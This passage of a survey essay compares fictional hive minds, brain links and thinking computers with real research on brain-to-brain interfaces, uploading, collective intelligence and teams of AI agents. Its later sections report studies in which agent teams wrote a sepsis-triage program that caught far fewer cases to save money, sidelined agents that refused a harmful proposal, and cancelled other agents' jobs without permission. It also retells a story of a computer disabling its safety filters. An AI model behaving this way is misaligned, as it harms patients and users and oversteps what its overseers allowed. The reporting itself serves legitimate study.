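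*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment in which the same University of Washington laboratory linked three people. Two "Senders" could see a falling block and the gap it had to fill, as in Tetris. A "Receiver" in another room saw the block but not the gap, and had to decide whether to turn it. Each Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second if they wanted the block turned, or one flashing 15 times a second if they didn't. Activity in the visual part of the brain follows the rhythm of a flashing light, so an electrode at the back of the head could show which light a Sender was watching.

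A computer then sent a magnetic pulse to the Receiver's visual cortex for each Sender. A strong pulse made the Receiver see a flash, which meant yes, and a weak one produced no flash, which meant no. The Receiver answered by looking at one of two flashing lights, and a second round gave everyone a chance to correct a mistake. Five groups attempted sixteen trials each, though a fault spoiled five of the first group's trials. On average they got 81 per cent right, against 50 per cent for guessing. The experimenters also falsified one Sender's advice in ten of the sixteen trials, and the Receivers learned to trust the other Sender.

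Each Sender could transmit one *bit* per round, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The computer took ten seconds to read the answer, and safety guidelines kept the two pulses eight seconds apart. Two bits therefore took at least eighteen seconds, a rate of about 0.11 bits per second. Errors reduced this further, and even the reliable Sender's choices conveyed only about a third of a bit each. Nothing resembling a thought passed between the participants. The Receivers knew what a flash meant because somebody had told them beforehand.

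Animal experiments with implanted electrodes come closer to the stories. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* describes one where signals from the motor cortex of a trained rat guided a second rat in the same task. In another, Deadwyler and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while rats did a short-term memory task, and transmitted it to the brains of untrained rats, which then did better at the task. This is the nearest thing to Picard's stolen knowledge, though doing better at one task is much less than remembering another animal's life.

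In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015) had two or three monkeys jointly move a virtual arm, with each monkey controlling only some of its directions. The monkeys' brain activity became more correlated after long training, but they received no signals from each other's brains and so did not share thoughts.

### How long a memory would take

More electrodes may not help much if people themselves are slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in information and act on it at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist enters about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. The rates for people who memorise packs of cards or solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded are within a factor of two of this. The senses collect about a billion bits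 per second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

Speech looks faster when its information rate is calculated from how hard it is to guess the next syllable with very little context. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research agency, puts that rate near 39 bits per second in all 17 languages studied. The rate stays similar because each syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits and people speak the denser languages more slowly. Someone following the whole sentence can guess much better, and by Zheng and Meister's method ordinary English narration carries only about 13 bits per second.

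How long a transfer would take also depends on how much information there is to send. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult's knowledge of English comes to about 12.5 million bits, mostly the meanings of words. They also cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer's estimate that a person remembers about a billion bits in total. Dividing these sizes by the rates gives the following times.

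| Rate | Knowledge of English | Everything a person remembers |
|---|---|---|
| BrainNet, 0.11 bits per second | 3.6 years | 285 years |
| Human behaviour, 10 bits per second | 14.5 days | 3.2 years |
| Speech, 39 bits per second | 3.7 days | 10 months |

These times assume that the link runs day and night without errors, that somebody has already compressed the knowledge perfectly, and that the receiving brain can use every bit as it arrives. The last assumption is the most generous. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a person learning English over 18 years stores about 1,900 bits of it a day, which would take just over three minutes to receive at 10 bits per second. Learners spend far longer than that listening and reading, so brains evidently need repetition and practice to store what they receive, and a faster link would not remove that need.

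The amount of data is less of an obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would collect less than 4 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer this in about five minutes. If the Borg can somehow read Picard's memories directly, they could plausibly copy all of them within minutes.

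Researchers disagree about whether an implant could exceed the limit of 10 bits per second. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has complained that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, so he could use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate the speed of their own thoughts because being able to think of any one of a thousand things next feels like thinking of them all at once.

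*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Boxuan Jiang (2026) also allows that thought inside the head could be faster, because every existing measurement has gone through a natural body. But Jiang points out that an implant with more electrodes would also pick up words a person considered and rejected, and movements they cancelled. The person would still have to confirm which of these they meant, which takes time. Simmons's machines would not have this problem, because they only want to use the neurons and never ask people what they meant.

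### From a prosthesis to a joined mind

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) proposed a way to join human brains in practice. They acknowledged that science fiction had presented similar ideas, but said that few people had seriously discussed whether these were possible. They did not cite any particular story.

Their argument starts from the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. They hold that cutting it leaves a patient with two conscious minds, so connecting two brains with enough fibres should turn two minds into one. They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections, but an implant they cite from 2006 had only 96 electrodes. The premise that cutting the corpus callosum produces two minds has since become less certain. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients in whom it had been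 cut. Both could report objects anywhere in view, in words or with either hand, but could not compare objects on opposite sides.

Sotala and Valpola expect that brains joined directly would have only one focus of attention between them. They prefer to connect people through an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A patient might first receive one to make up for ageing or damaged tissue. The brain and the device would each learn what the other's signals predict, probably over months or years. Memories could then spread into the device, much as they already move from the hippocampus to the cortex.

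Once two people each had an exocortex, engineers could connect the devices so that each person could draw on the other's memories while keeping a separate train of thought. If a device kept taking over the work of its owner's failing brain, the owner would end up almost entirely inside it.

This plan requires the cortex to use roughly the same learning method everywhere, so that engineers need to copy only one. Some evidence suggests that it does. When surgeons reroute nerve fibres from the eyes of a young animal to the region that normally handles hearing, that region learns to process vision. Adults can learn to see crudely through a grid of electrodes on the tongue. The plan also requires attention to work by competition, with areas of the cortex supporting each other's interpretations until one wins, because an exocortex could then add its own support.

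A serious objection is that two brains represent the same thing differently. The units of networks A and B, for example, were in opposite orders, so their average failed. Suppose a group of neurons in Albert's brain responds to dogs, and the group in the same place in Bob's brain responds to staircases. If a wire connected the two groups, Bob would think of a staircase whenever Albert saw a dog. The two halves of a single brain don't have this problem because they grow up connected.

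Sotala and Valpola have an answer to this objection, though they do not phrase the objection this way. The cortex learns what its incoming signals mean, so Bob's brain could in time learn that this signal means a dog. They also suggest a standard interface for exocortices, which people would learn once and could then use with strangers, as they do with a language.

Brain scans give this answer some support. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people watching the same film and found a mathematical rotation that lined up one viewer's brain activity patterns with another's. A program trained on other people's scans could then identify what someone was looking at about as well as a program trained on that person's own scans. But each point in such a scan averages the activity of a great many neurons, so the scans reveal little about how individual neurons differ.

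The method also depends on experiences that both people have had, but the main reason to join minds is to share what only one of them knows. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who joins with a physicist and notices connections that neither could see alone. No film would provide a match in the economist's brain for an idea that only the physicist has. The physicist's brain could do the physics and send its conclusions across, but the economist's brain would still have to learn enough to recognise them, as it does when the two people talk.

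Physical skills would be even harder to pass on. Boxuan Jiang notes that a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.

If the merger works anyway, Albert and Bob become "Albob", who remembers both their lives. Sotala and Valpola write that Albob is both men on some theories of personal identity, while on others he is a new person and the two originals no longer exist. They ask whether joining someone by force would be murder if the originals do not survive, a question the Borg also raise. They also worry about competition. If merged minds can copy themselves and do better work, people who don't mind losing their identity could come to outnumber those who do, without any conquest.

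Matthews favours a weaker connection, which programmers would call "loose coupling". People would link up when they chose, through public standards and with filters they controlled, and most of their thoughts would stay private. This would give up much of what the economist hoped for but make a Borg harder to build.

### Scanning a brain into a computer

*Uploading* means copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes doing this either by gradually replacing the brain's parts, as an exocortex might, or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Most recent progress has been in scanning, and the most detailed methods destroy the brain, as the one in *Software* does. Researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and use AI to trace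 every nerve cell from slice to slice.

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple simulation from this wiring, and it correctly predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar and which ones trigger feeding. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. Before cutting up the tissue, the team recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos.

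The MICrONS images take up about 1,600 terabytes. A human brain has more than a million times the volume, so images of a whole one at the same resolution would take up about two billion terabytes. Nearly all of this data would show cell membranes and fluid rather than anything a person knows, but nobody can yet tell which details a simulation could leave out.

A wiring diagram is also not enough to reproduce a mind. Biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, and they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. The microscope does not directly show how strong each connection is, or how the chemicals around the cells change their behaviour. Recordings from living tissue, like those of the MICrONS mouse, are one way to fill this gap. In 2025 and 2026, uploading research consisted of maps of small brains and pieces of larger ones, plus simulations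 that reproduced some of a fly's behaviour, and nobody had uploaded a mouse or a person.

Better microscopes would not settle whether a person survives uploading. Häggström (2021), in *Aspects of Mind Uploading*, reviews the arguments over whether an upload would be conscious and the same person, and finds whether to pursue the technology "as unclear as ever". Rucker's recorded Cobb is confident that he is still Cobb, but the robots could have played the recording in two bodies at once, and both copies would have been equally confident.

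### Human thought without the brains

While uploading remained a distant prospect, computers took in an enormous amount of human thought from what people had already written, a route that these stories overlooked. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla learned from 1.4 trillion words and parts of words. At about four characters each, these would take Zheng and Meister's expert typist nearly eighteen thousand years to type without a break. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than ten times as much text.

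Writing also gets round the problem that no two brains use the same code, because authors translate their thoughts into a shared language. As in distillation, a language model needs only the brain's outputs. It therefore misses whatever people did not write down, including most of what Picard's captors would have wanted and nearly all of a pianist's physical skill. Rucker later came closer to the language model with the "lifebox", a device that asks people about their lives and then answers questions in their manner.

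Training models on books took nothing from the authors' minds. The stories were more accurate about consent, since AI companies rarely asked the authors first. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

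## One mind in many bodies, and groups that think

A language model trained on the writing of millions of people is a single program, but companies run many copies at once and increasingly have them work as a team. Science fiction has two main designs for such a collective. In the central design, one brain does the thinking and many bodies carry out its orders. In the distributed design, the mind exists only while the members exchange signals, and no member contains it. Both kinds of story usually assume that the collective is united and more capable than its members. Researchers can test these assumptions by studying ants, human groups and teams of AI agents.

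### One brain and its limbs

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is a pure example of the central design, with one electronic brain on a distant planet controlling all the robots. The robots, called humanoids, arrive in a town where a man named Underhill sells ordinary household robots, and they offer to serve everyone for free. Their inventor, Sledge, built the brain "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". It follows this purpose so strictly that people may no longer drive, handle sharp tools or look unhappy.

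Bodies with no will of their own can't disagree, so they stay united. But anyone who destroys the brain that controls them defeats them all. Sledge tries to do this from Underhill's home, but the brain has already protected itself. The humanoids then operate on Sledge's own brain, and he wakes up cheerful, believing that he never invented them.

Human officers have more success in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game*. The hero of an earlier war won it by destroying the ship carrying a hive queen, after which the rest of the alien fleet stopped fighting. The queens do all the thinking for their workers, and their orders arrive instantly at any distance, so a hive never suffers the delays that weaken Swanwick's Comprise.

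The Borg were originally closer to the distributed design, with no leader and no bridge or command centre on their ship. *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996) added a queen who speaks for the whole collective, which gave the film a villain who could hold a conversation. She also gave the Borg a single point of failure, because the drones around her fail when the heroes kill her.

### Minds that exist in the exchange

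In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Tines are dog-like animals that live in packs of about four to eight. A single member is little smarter than a dog, but a pack together forms one person, with one name and one character. Its members think together by constantly exchanging high-pitched sound through membranes on their bodies. Packs talk to each other at a lower pitch, so they can converse without mixing their thoughts.

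When a pack loses a member, it loses part of its mind. After one of Wickwrackrum's four members dies in an ambush, the survivors are "just the three, trying to make a person", in a passage quoted by Matthews. They later take in the survivor of another broken pack and become a new person, Wickwrackscar, who keeps much of the old one. The ruler Woodcarver has preserved her character for centuries by replacing dead members with their own offspring, though this has led to inbreeding.

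Packs that come too close hear each other's thoughts as noise. They become confused and can lose their separate minds, as happens in close combat and in mating. So they normally keep several metres apart and cannot work shoulder to shoulder as people do. When they acquire radio, one pack spreads its members over an area almost as wide as a castle and feels as if it has a god's view.

Vinge's limits are sensible, but the link probably carries too little information. In good conditions, a band of high-pitched sound could carry perhaps a few hundred thousand bits per second. That is thousands of times the rate of human speech, but very little compared with what passes through the 200 million or more nerve fibres that connect the two halves of a human brain.

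The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined a mind made of much simpler parts. In a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), an anteater converses with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony, by drawing trails in damp ground and reading her replies in how the ants rearrange themselves. No ant understands the conversation, and the anteater can eat some of them without harming his friend. The same ants once belonged to a colony with a different personality, until a storm scattered them and the survivors regrouped as Aunt Hillary. Hofstadter meant this as an analogy for the brain, whose cells don't understand anything either. A Tine pack changes character with every new member, but Aunt Hillary's character depends far more on how her ants are arranged than on which ants they are.

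In Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud* (1957), a scientist explains how separate creatures in an interstellar cloud could have become one. As communication improved, "a thought would no sooner be thought than communicated", and the individuals would have merged into a coherent whole. The explanation assumes that better communication is enough to produce unity, which experiments with AI agents can test.

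### Ants without a commander

Real ant colonies are more like Aunt Hillary than like Card's aliens, at least in having nobody in charge. The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, whom Matthews quotes, write that no worker's brain contains a plan of the colony. Order comes from many ants each responding to what is nearby.

In 1989 Simon Goss and colleagues showed that a colony of Argentine ants can find the shorter of two paths without any ant comparing them. They connected a nest to food by a bridge with a long branch and a short one. These ants leave scent as they walk and prefer the more strongly scented path. Ants that happened to take the short branch came back sooner, so scent built up faster there and attracted more ants. Soon most of the ants were using the short branch.

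The same process can also preserve a mistake. When the experimenters added the short branch only after the ants had marked the long one, most of the ants stayed on the long one. Army ants that lose their trail sometimes follow each other in a circle until they die of exhaustion. The colony can do something that no single ant can, as the distributed design requires, but it can also do worse than an ant walking alone. Scent and a simple preference are enough to explain the result of the bridge experiment, without a mind like Aunt Hillary's.

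### When a majority is wiser than its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a vote should be better than one person's judgement. Suppose each voter answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8 per cent. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent.

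This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, requires no telepathy or discussion, and it implies that a large enough group will almost always be right if two conditions hold. The first is that each voter must be right more often than not. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right only about 25 per cent of the time. The second is that the voters' errors must be independent. In real groups they seldom are, because members rely on the same information, as when people read the same newspapers or ants follow the same scent.

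The cost of shared errors is easiest to calculate for a group that averages its members' estimates of some number. Let σ² be the variance of one member's error, which measures how widely the error scatters. Let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The average of n estimates contains n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ², all divided by n². This simplifies to:

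variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding members shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, ρ. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of fully independent members that would do equally well.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 members | Worth of 100 members | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
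| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred members are equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones, and a million would be barely better. Williamson's humanoids belong in the bottom row, because one brain makes every judgement. Their many eyes give it more information, but if it misunderstands what "harm" means, it makes the same mistake in every house at once.

Stapledon made the same point without algebra by contrasting his near-identical Martians with his varied last humans. The formula supports him on the errors that members share, but it has no bearing on whether an average could be a mind.

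### Is there a general group ability?

Psychologists have also asked whether some groups are good at many tasks, as some people are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and one statistical factor usually explains 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in their scores. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor among 699 people working in groups.

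In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources. The average correlation between scores on different tasks was 0.28, and one factor explained 43 per cent of the variation. A group's score on this factor predicted how well it then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The members' average intelligence was not a statistically significant predictor of how well the group played. In the second study, with 152 groups of two to five, one factor explained 44 per cent of the variation.

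Groups scored lower when a few people dominated the conversation, and higher when members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) cautions that many people get close to full marks on the photograph test, so it may not distinguish well between them.

Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six published samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found the evidence for a general factor weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Some groups also seemed not to have tried, and because a group that makes no effort does badly on every task, such groups can make scores correlate for reasons unrelated to ability. The data were also nested, so the results were not all independent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence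 in Groups* that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support their explanation.

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl, Kim and colleagues including Woolley and Malone, offered a larger defence, pooling 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, and how members worked together was about twice as important for predicting that factor as their individual skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), which analysed a dataset of the same size, favours three connected abilities: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

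The strongest reason for doubt is that the result depends on who does the research. *g versus c* (Rowe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 samples containing 1,359 groups and found that Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor every time they tried, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. *High-performing teams* (Rowe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If Riedl's team is right, the exchange between members matters more than their separate abilities, as it does for Vinge and Sturgeon. Bates and Gupta's results suggest instead that a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are.

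Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, repeated the search with 108 groups of language models. One factor explained 66.3 per cent of the variation. The eight models ranged from weak to fairly strong, which makes this result less surprising, since a group of strong models should do better at almost everything. But the arrangement of a group mattered more than its members' average ability. Groups did better when the stronger models had more connections, and in most cases the best arrangement put the strongest model at the centre. The models were old ones, such as GPT-3.5, but the finding supports the central design more than Woolley's results on conversation do.

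### When several AI agents beat one

An AI *agent* is a language model that can act in several steps, for example by searching files or running programs. A team of agents often does better than one, but it uses more computing power. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the reported advantage disappears when a single model can answer the same question several times and take a vote among its answers. But voting soon stops helping, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

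He and colleagues therefore compared groups with independent agents that had the same total budget. Under their hardest standard, the independent agents succeed if any one of them finds the right answer. No way of choosing among separate answers can beat this, so a group that does must have gained something by communicating. Groups beat this standard when each agent held different facts and passed them on. With a model of 27 billion weights, they beat it by about a third. When every agent had all the information, existing methods did not beat even a simple vote with the same budget.

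In another experiment, each agent could read only one message but could give its allowance to another agent. Although the agents were identical, they turned some members into hubs that read much more than the rest, and accuracy rose by 18 percentage points. This supports the idea behind the distributed design, that order can arise without an assigned leader, although the group still organised itself around hubs.

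The type of task also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the instructions, tools and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1 per cent, while a single agent scored 34.9. The team's members could research different parts of a question at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its computing budget on messages.

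Extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. In the journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), a threshold of this kind correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of the configurations used to check it. Kim and colleagues treat it as a practical rule rather than a universal law. As models improve, teams should help with fewer of today's tasks, but harder tasks will remain.

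*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that a large number of agents worked together to produce OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Teams of agents can therefore do mathematics of the highest standard, as one would expect of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. The result does not show how well one agent would have done with the same amount of computing.

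Connecting many AI agents achieves very little by itself, though connection is enough to wake the telephone exchanges in Clarke's story. *Superminds Test* (2026) examines whether the members of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, could solve problems together. Their joint accuracy was 0.14 per cent, roughly a hundredth of what a single leading model achieved, mainly because 98.4 per cent of posts received no comments.

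### Copies that do not act as one

Identical agents can get in each other's way, though fiction often treats sameness as the source of unity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents choosing between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The agents received identical prompts and could not see each other's choices. In some runs, after hearing that the larger service had worked for somebody, they all chose it, and the group completed only six jobs. If each had chosen it at random with a probability of 81 per cent, the group would have completed 7.29 on average. A single mind controlling all nine could have completed eight by sending two to the smaller service.

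Giving the agents different roles can help them work together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, researchers gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, and the agents then behaved in different and complementary ways. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that ability did not predict cooperation among eight models, even when helping had no downside for them and they were instructed to help.

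A collective can also be less careful than its members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the test data made it impossible to do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

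With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own therefore does not show how a team of its copies will behave. The teams' sepsis programs saved money by treating fewer patients, but the teams gave up much more safety to save it than the single agent did.

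Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed that it missed patients or tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap between teams and single agents. The evidence was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

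The original team had a manager at its centre, much as a hive has a queen in Card's novel. But the team was not one mind, because the coders were separate agents that looked after their own parts, while Card's workers carry out a single will.

A group can appear united without anyone changing their mind if it excludes the members who disagree. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of AI agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. On average, the teams did better than single agents at business and worse at ethics. When some agents in a simulated consultancy refused to work on a harmful proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the objectors had no part in the final proposal. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point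 ethics scale, and they were still 2.27 points ahead when the researchers left out all refusals.

Those teams had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues instead gave each agent a different person to serve, in 77 scenarios where people had to share something such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that received everyone's requests. This comparison is a fairly direct test of Williamson's design, since the coordinator does all the thinking for everybody.

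The coordinator generally did better than the team. In the shared-budget scenarios, Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64 per cent of the best possible value as a coordinator and 30 per cent as a team. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission. This usually went with a higher total score, but the agents were not acting as one mind.

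The central coordinator lost its advantage when teams of four and eight were given a leader with clear priorities. In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. The clinic results also counted against Hoyle's idea that communication produces unity. For four of the five models, agents that could read shared patient notes but not message each other did at least as well as agents that could message.

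One cause of failure was that an AI agent could finish a job before reading its teammates' messages. Hoyle's cloud and Vinge's packs do not have this delay, and a Tine hears the other members' thoughts as they occur. In scenarios where agents booked trips or ordered food for a group, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1 per cent of these reruns, compared with 45.5 per cent without the rule.

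## How well the stories described computers

Stories about machine minds also contain guesses about ordinary computers, such as their size and how people would use them. Three examples cover most of the range. Isaac Asimov's Multivac, which appeared in a series of stories beginning in 1955, is one vast computer that serves a whole country or planet. Murray Leinster's *A Logic Named Joe* (1946) had already put a linked computer, called a "logic", in every home. HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, is a talking computer that runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew.

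### Size and number

In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), Multivac is half a mile long and fifty technicians walk its corridors. Asimov based the name on UNIVAC, a 1951 computer with about five thousand tubes, because he thought "Univac" meant a machine with only one vacuum tube. On election night in 1952, the television network CBS had used a UNIVAC to forecast the result from early returns, while in the story Multivac needs to question only one voter.

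In 1955 people could reasonably expect harder jobs to need bigger machines. Some data centres in 2026 are about as big as Multivac, but each contains thousands of separate computers, and billions of people carry a computer in their pocket. The microprocessor, which from 1971 put a computer's central circuits on one chip, made this possible. Most writers failed to foresee it, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Computers*. John Wyndham's *The Outward Urge* (1959) still has punched cards in 2044. Howard Fast put a computer in a six-inch cube in "The Martian Shop", also from 1959, but to show that no foreseeable human technology could make one so small.

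The computer scientist John Regehr says writers usually went wrong by imagining larger, smarter versions of the computers of their day. Asimov partly avoided this mistake in "The Last Question", where a family spaceship carries a small "Microvac" far more complex than the old Multivac. However, the small machine appears only after people have begun to settle other stars.

HAL is about as large as a school bus, but by 1968 there was reason to expect smaller computers. The engineer Gordon Moore had written in 1965 that cheap chips would lead to home computers. Stork (2001) notes in *The HAL 9000 Computer and the Vision of 2001* that the film shows no laptops or pocket computers. This is a little harsh, because the astronauts watch television on flat tablets at dinner, and Clarke's novel describes a "Newspad" that fetches the world's newspapers.

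### Networks

Each of Leinster's logics has a screen and keys. People type a request, and the answer comes from a "tank", a building full of recorded facts and broadcasts that is connected to all the other tanks in the country. People use logics for video calls, weather forecasts, share prices and their children's homework.

Leinster must have written the story before the US Army showed the press its electronic computer ENIAC in February 1946, because the magazine that printed the story was dated March. Parts of the idea already existed. In 1940 the engineer George Stibitz operated a calculator in New York from a teletype in New Hampshire. In 1945 Vannevar Bush described a desk with screens and a keyboard that would hold a library on microfilm, but neither man had proposed a terminal in every home.

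The story also describes dependence on computers well. When the narrator, a repairman, begs the tank's staff to shut it down, they reply that it has done the computing for every business office for years and that nobody remembers how to live without it. Unlike the web, where anyone can publish, a tank holds only facts that technicians have added. The information that causes so much trouble in the story is therefore always true, such as a neighbour's real age.

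Asimov came closer to describing networked computers in "Anniversary" (1959), where people consult Multivac from a terminal at home. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has only a radio link to Earth. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, carried its first message the following year. Even after networks existed, writers tended to copy what they knew. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that the galactic message system in Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* reproduces the newsgroups of 1992, including the incoherent posts.

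### Programs and learning

In Leinster's story, a manufacturing flaw too small for gauges to detect gives ambition to one logic, which the repairman later names Joe. Joe rearranges the relays in the tank so that every logic in town offers to tell people how to do anything they want, including counterfeiting money. The repairman ends the crisis by unplugging Joe and hiding it in his cellar.

Keeping Joe in the cellar works because its character is in its hardware. In 1945 John von Neumann described a computer that would keep its instructions in memory along with its data, and almost every computer since has worked this way. Instructions in memory can be copied, so if Joe had been a program, any other logic could have run it, even with Joe in the cellar. HAL also depends on its hardware. The surviving astronaut removes its memory blocks one by one until it can only sing a song that its instructor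 taught it, and no copy takes over.

Clarke's description of how machines learn was much more accurate. In his novel, researchers in the 1980s find out how to grow neural networks automatically under a learning program, and the result is too complex for anyone to know in detail. He credits the method to Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, who both advised on the film. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had built a simple network that learned by adjusting its connections, and Arthur Samuel's program had learned to play draughts better than Samuel did. Developers in 2026 train far larger networks and still can't fully explain how a particular one reaches its answers. However, today's models learn from enormous collections of text, while HAL had an instructor.

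### Language, refusals and mistakes

Joe communicates in typed English and sometimes asks for details before answering. When a man jokingly asks how to get rid of his wife, Joe asks whether she is blonde or brunette, then recommends a poison that kills only blonde women. HAL speaks and listens. Among real machines of the 1960s, IBM's Shoebox recognised sixteen spoken words, and Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA kept up a typed conversation by turning people's statements into questions. Conversation as fluent as HAL's is ordinary in 2026. Leinster's repairman complains that a logic can't explain what a wife means by "Oh, you think so, do you?", but a chatbot would now give a plausible explanation.

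Logics have "censor circuits" that are supposed to block dangerous questions with the message "Public Policy Forbids This Service". Joe disables them. The tank's staff then try to block access to records on explosives and murder, but the poison that kills blondes wasn't in any record, because the logic had worked it out by combining other facts. AI companies now have the same problem. They train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data, but a capable model may be able to work out what was removed.

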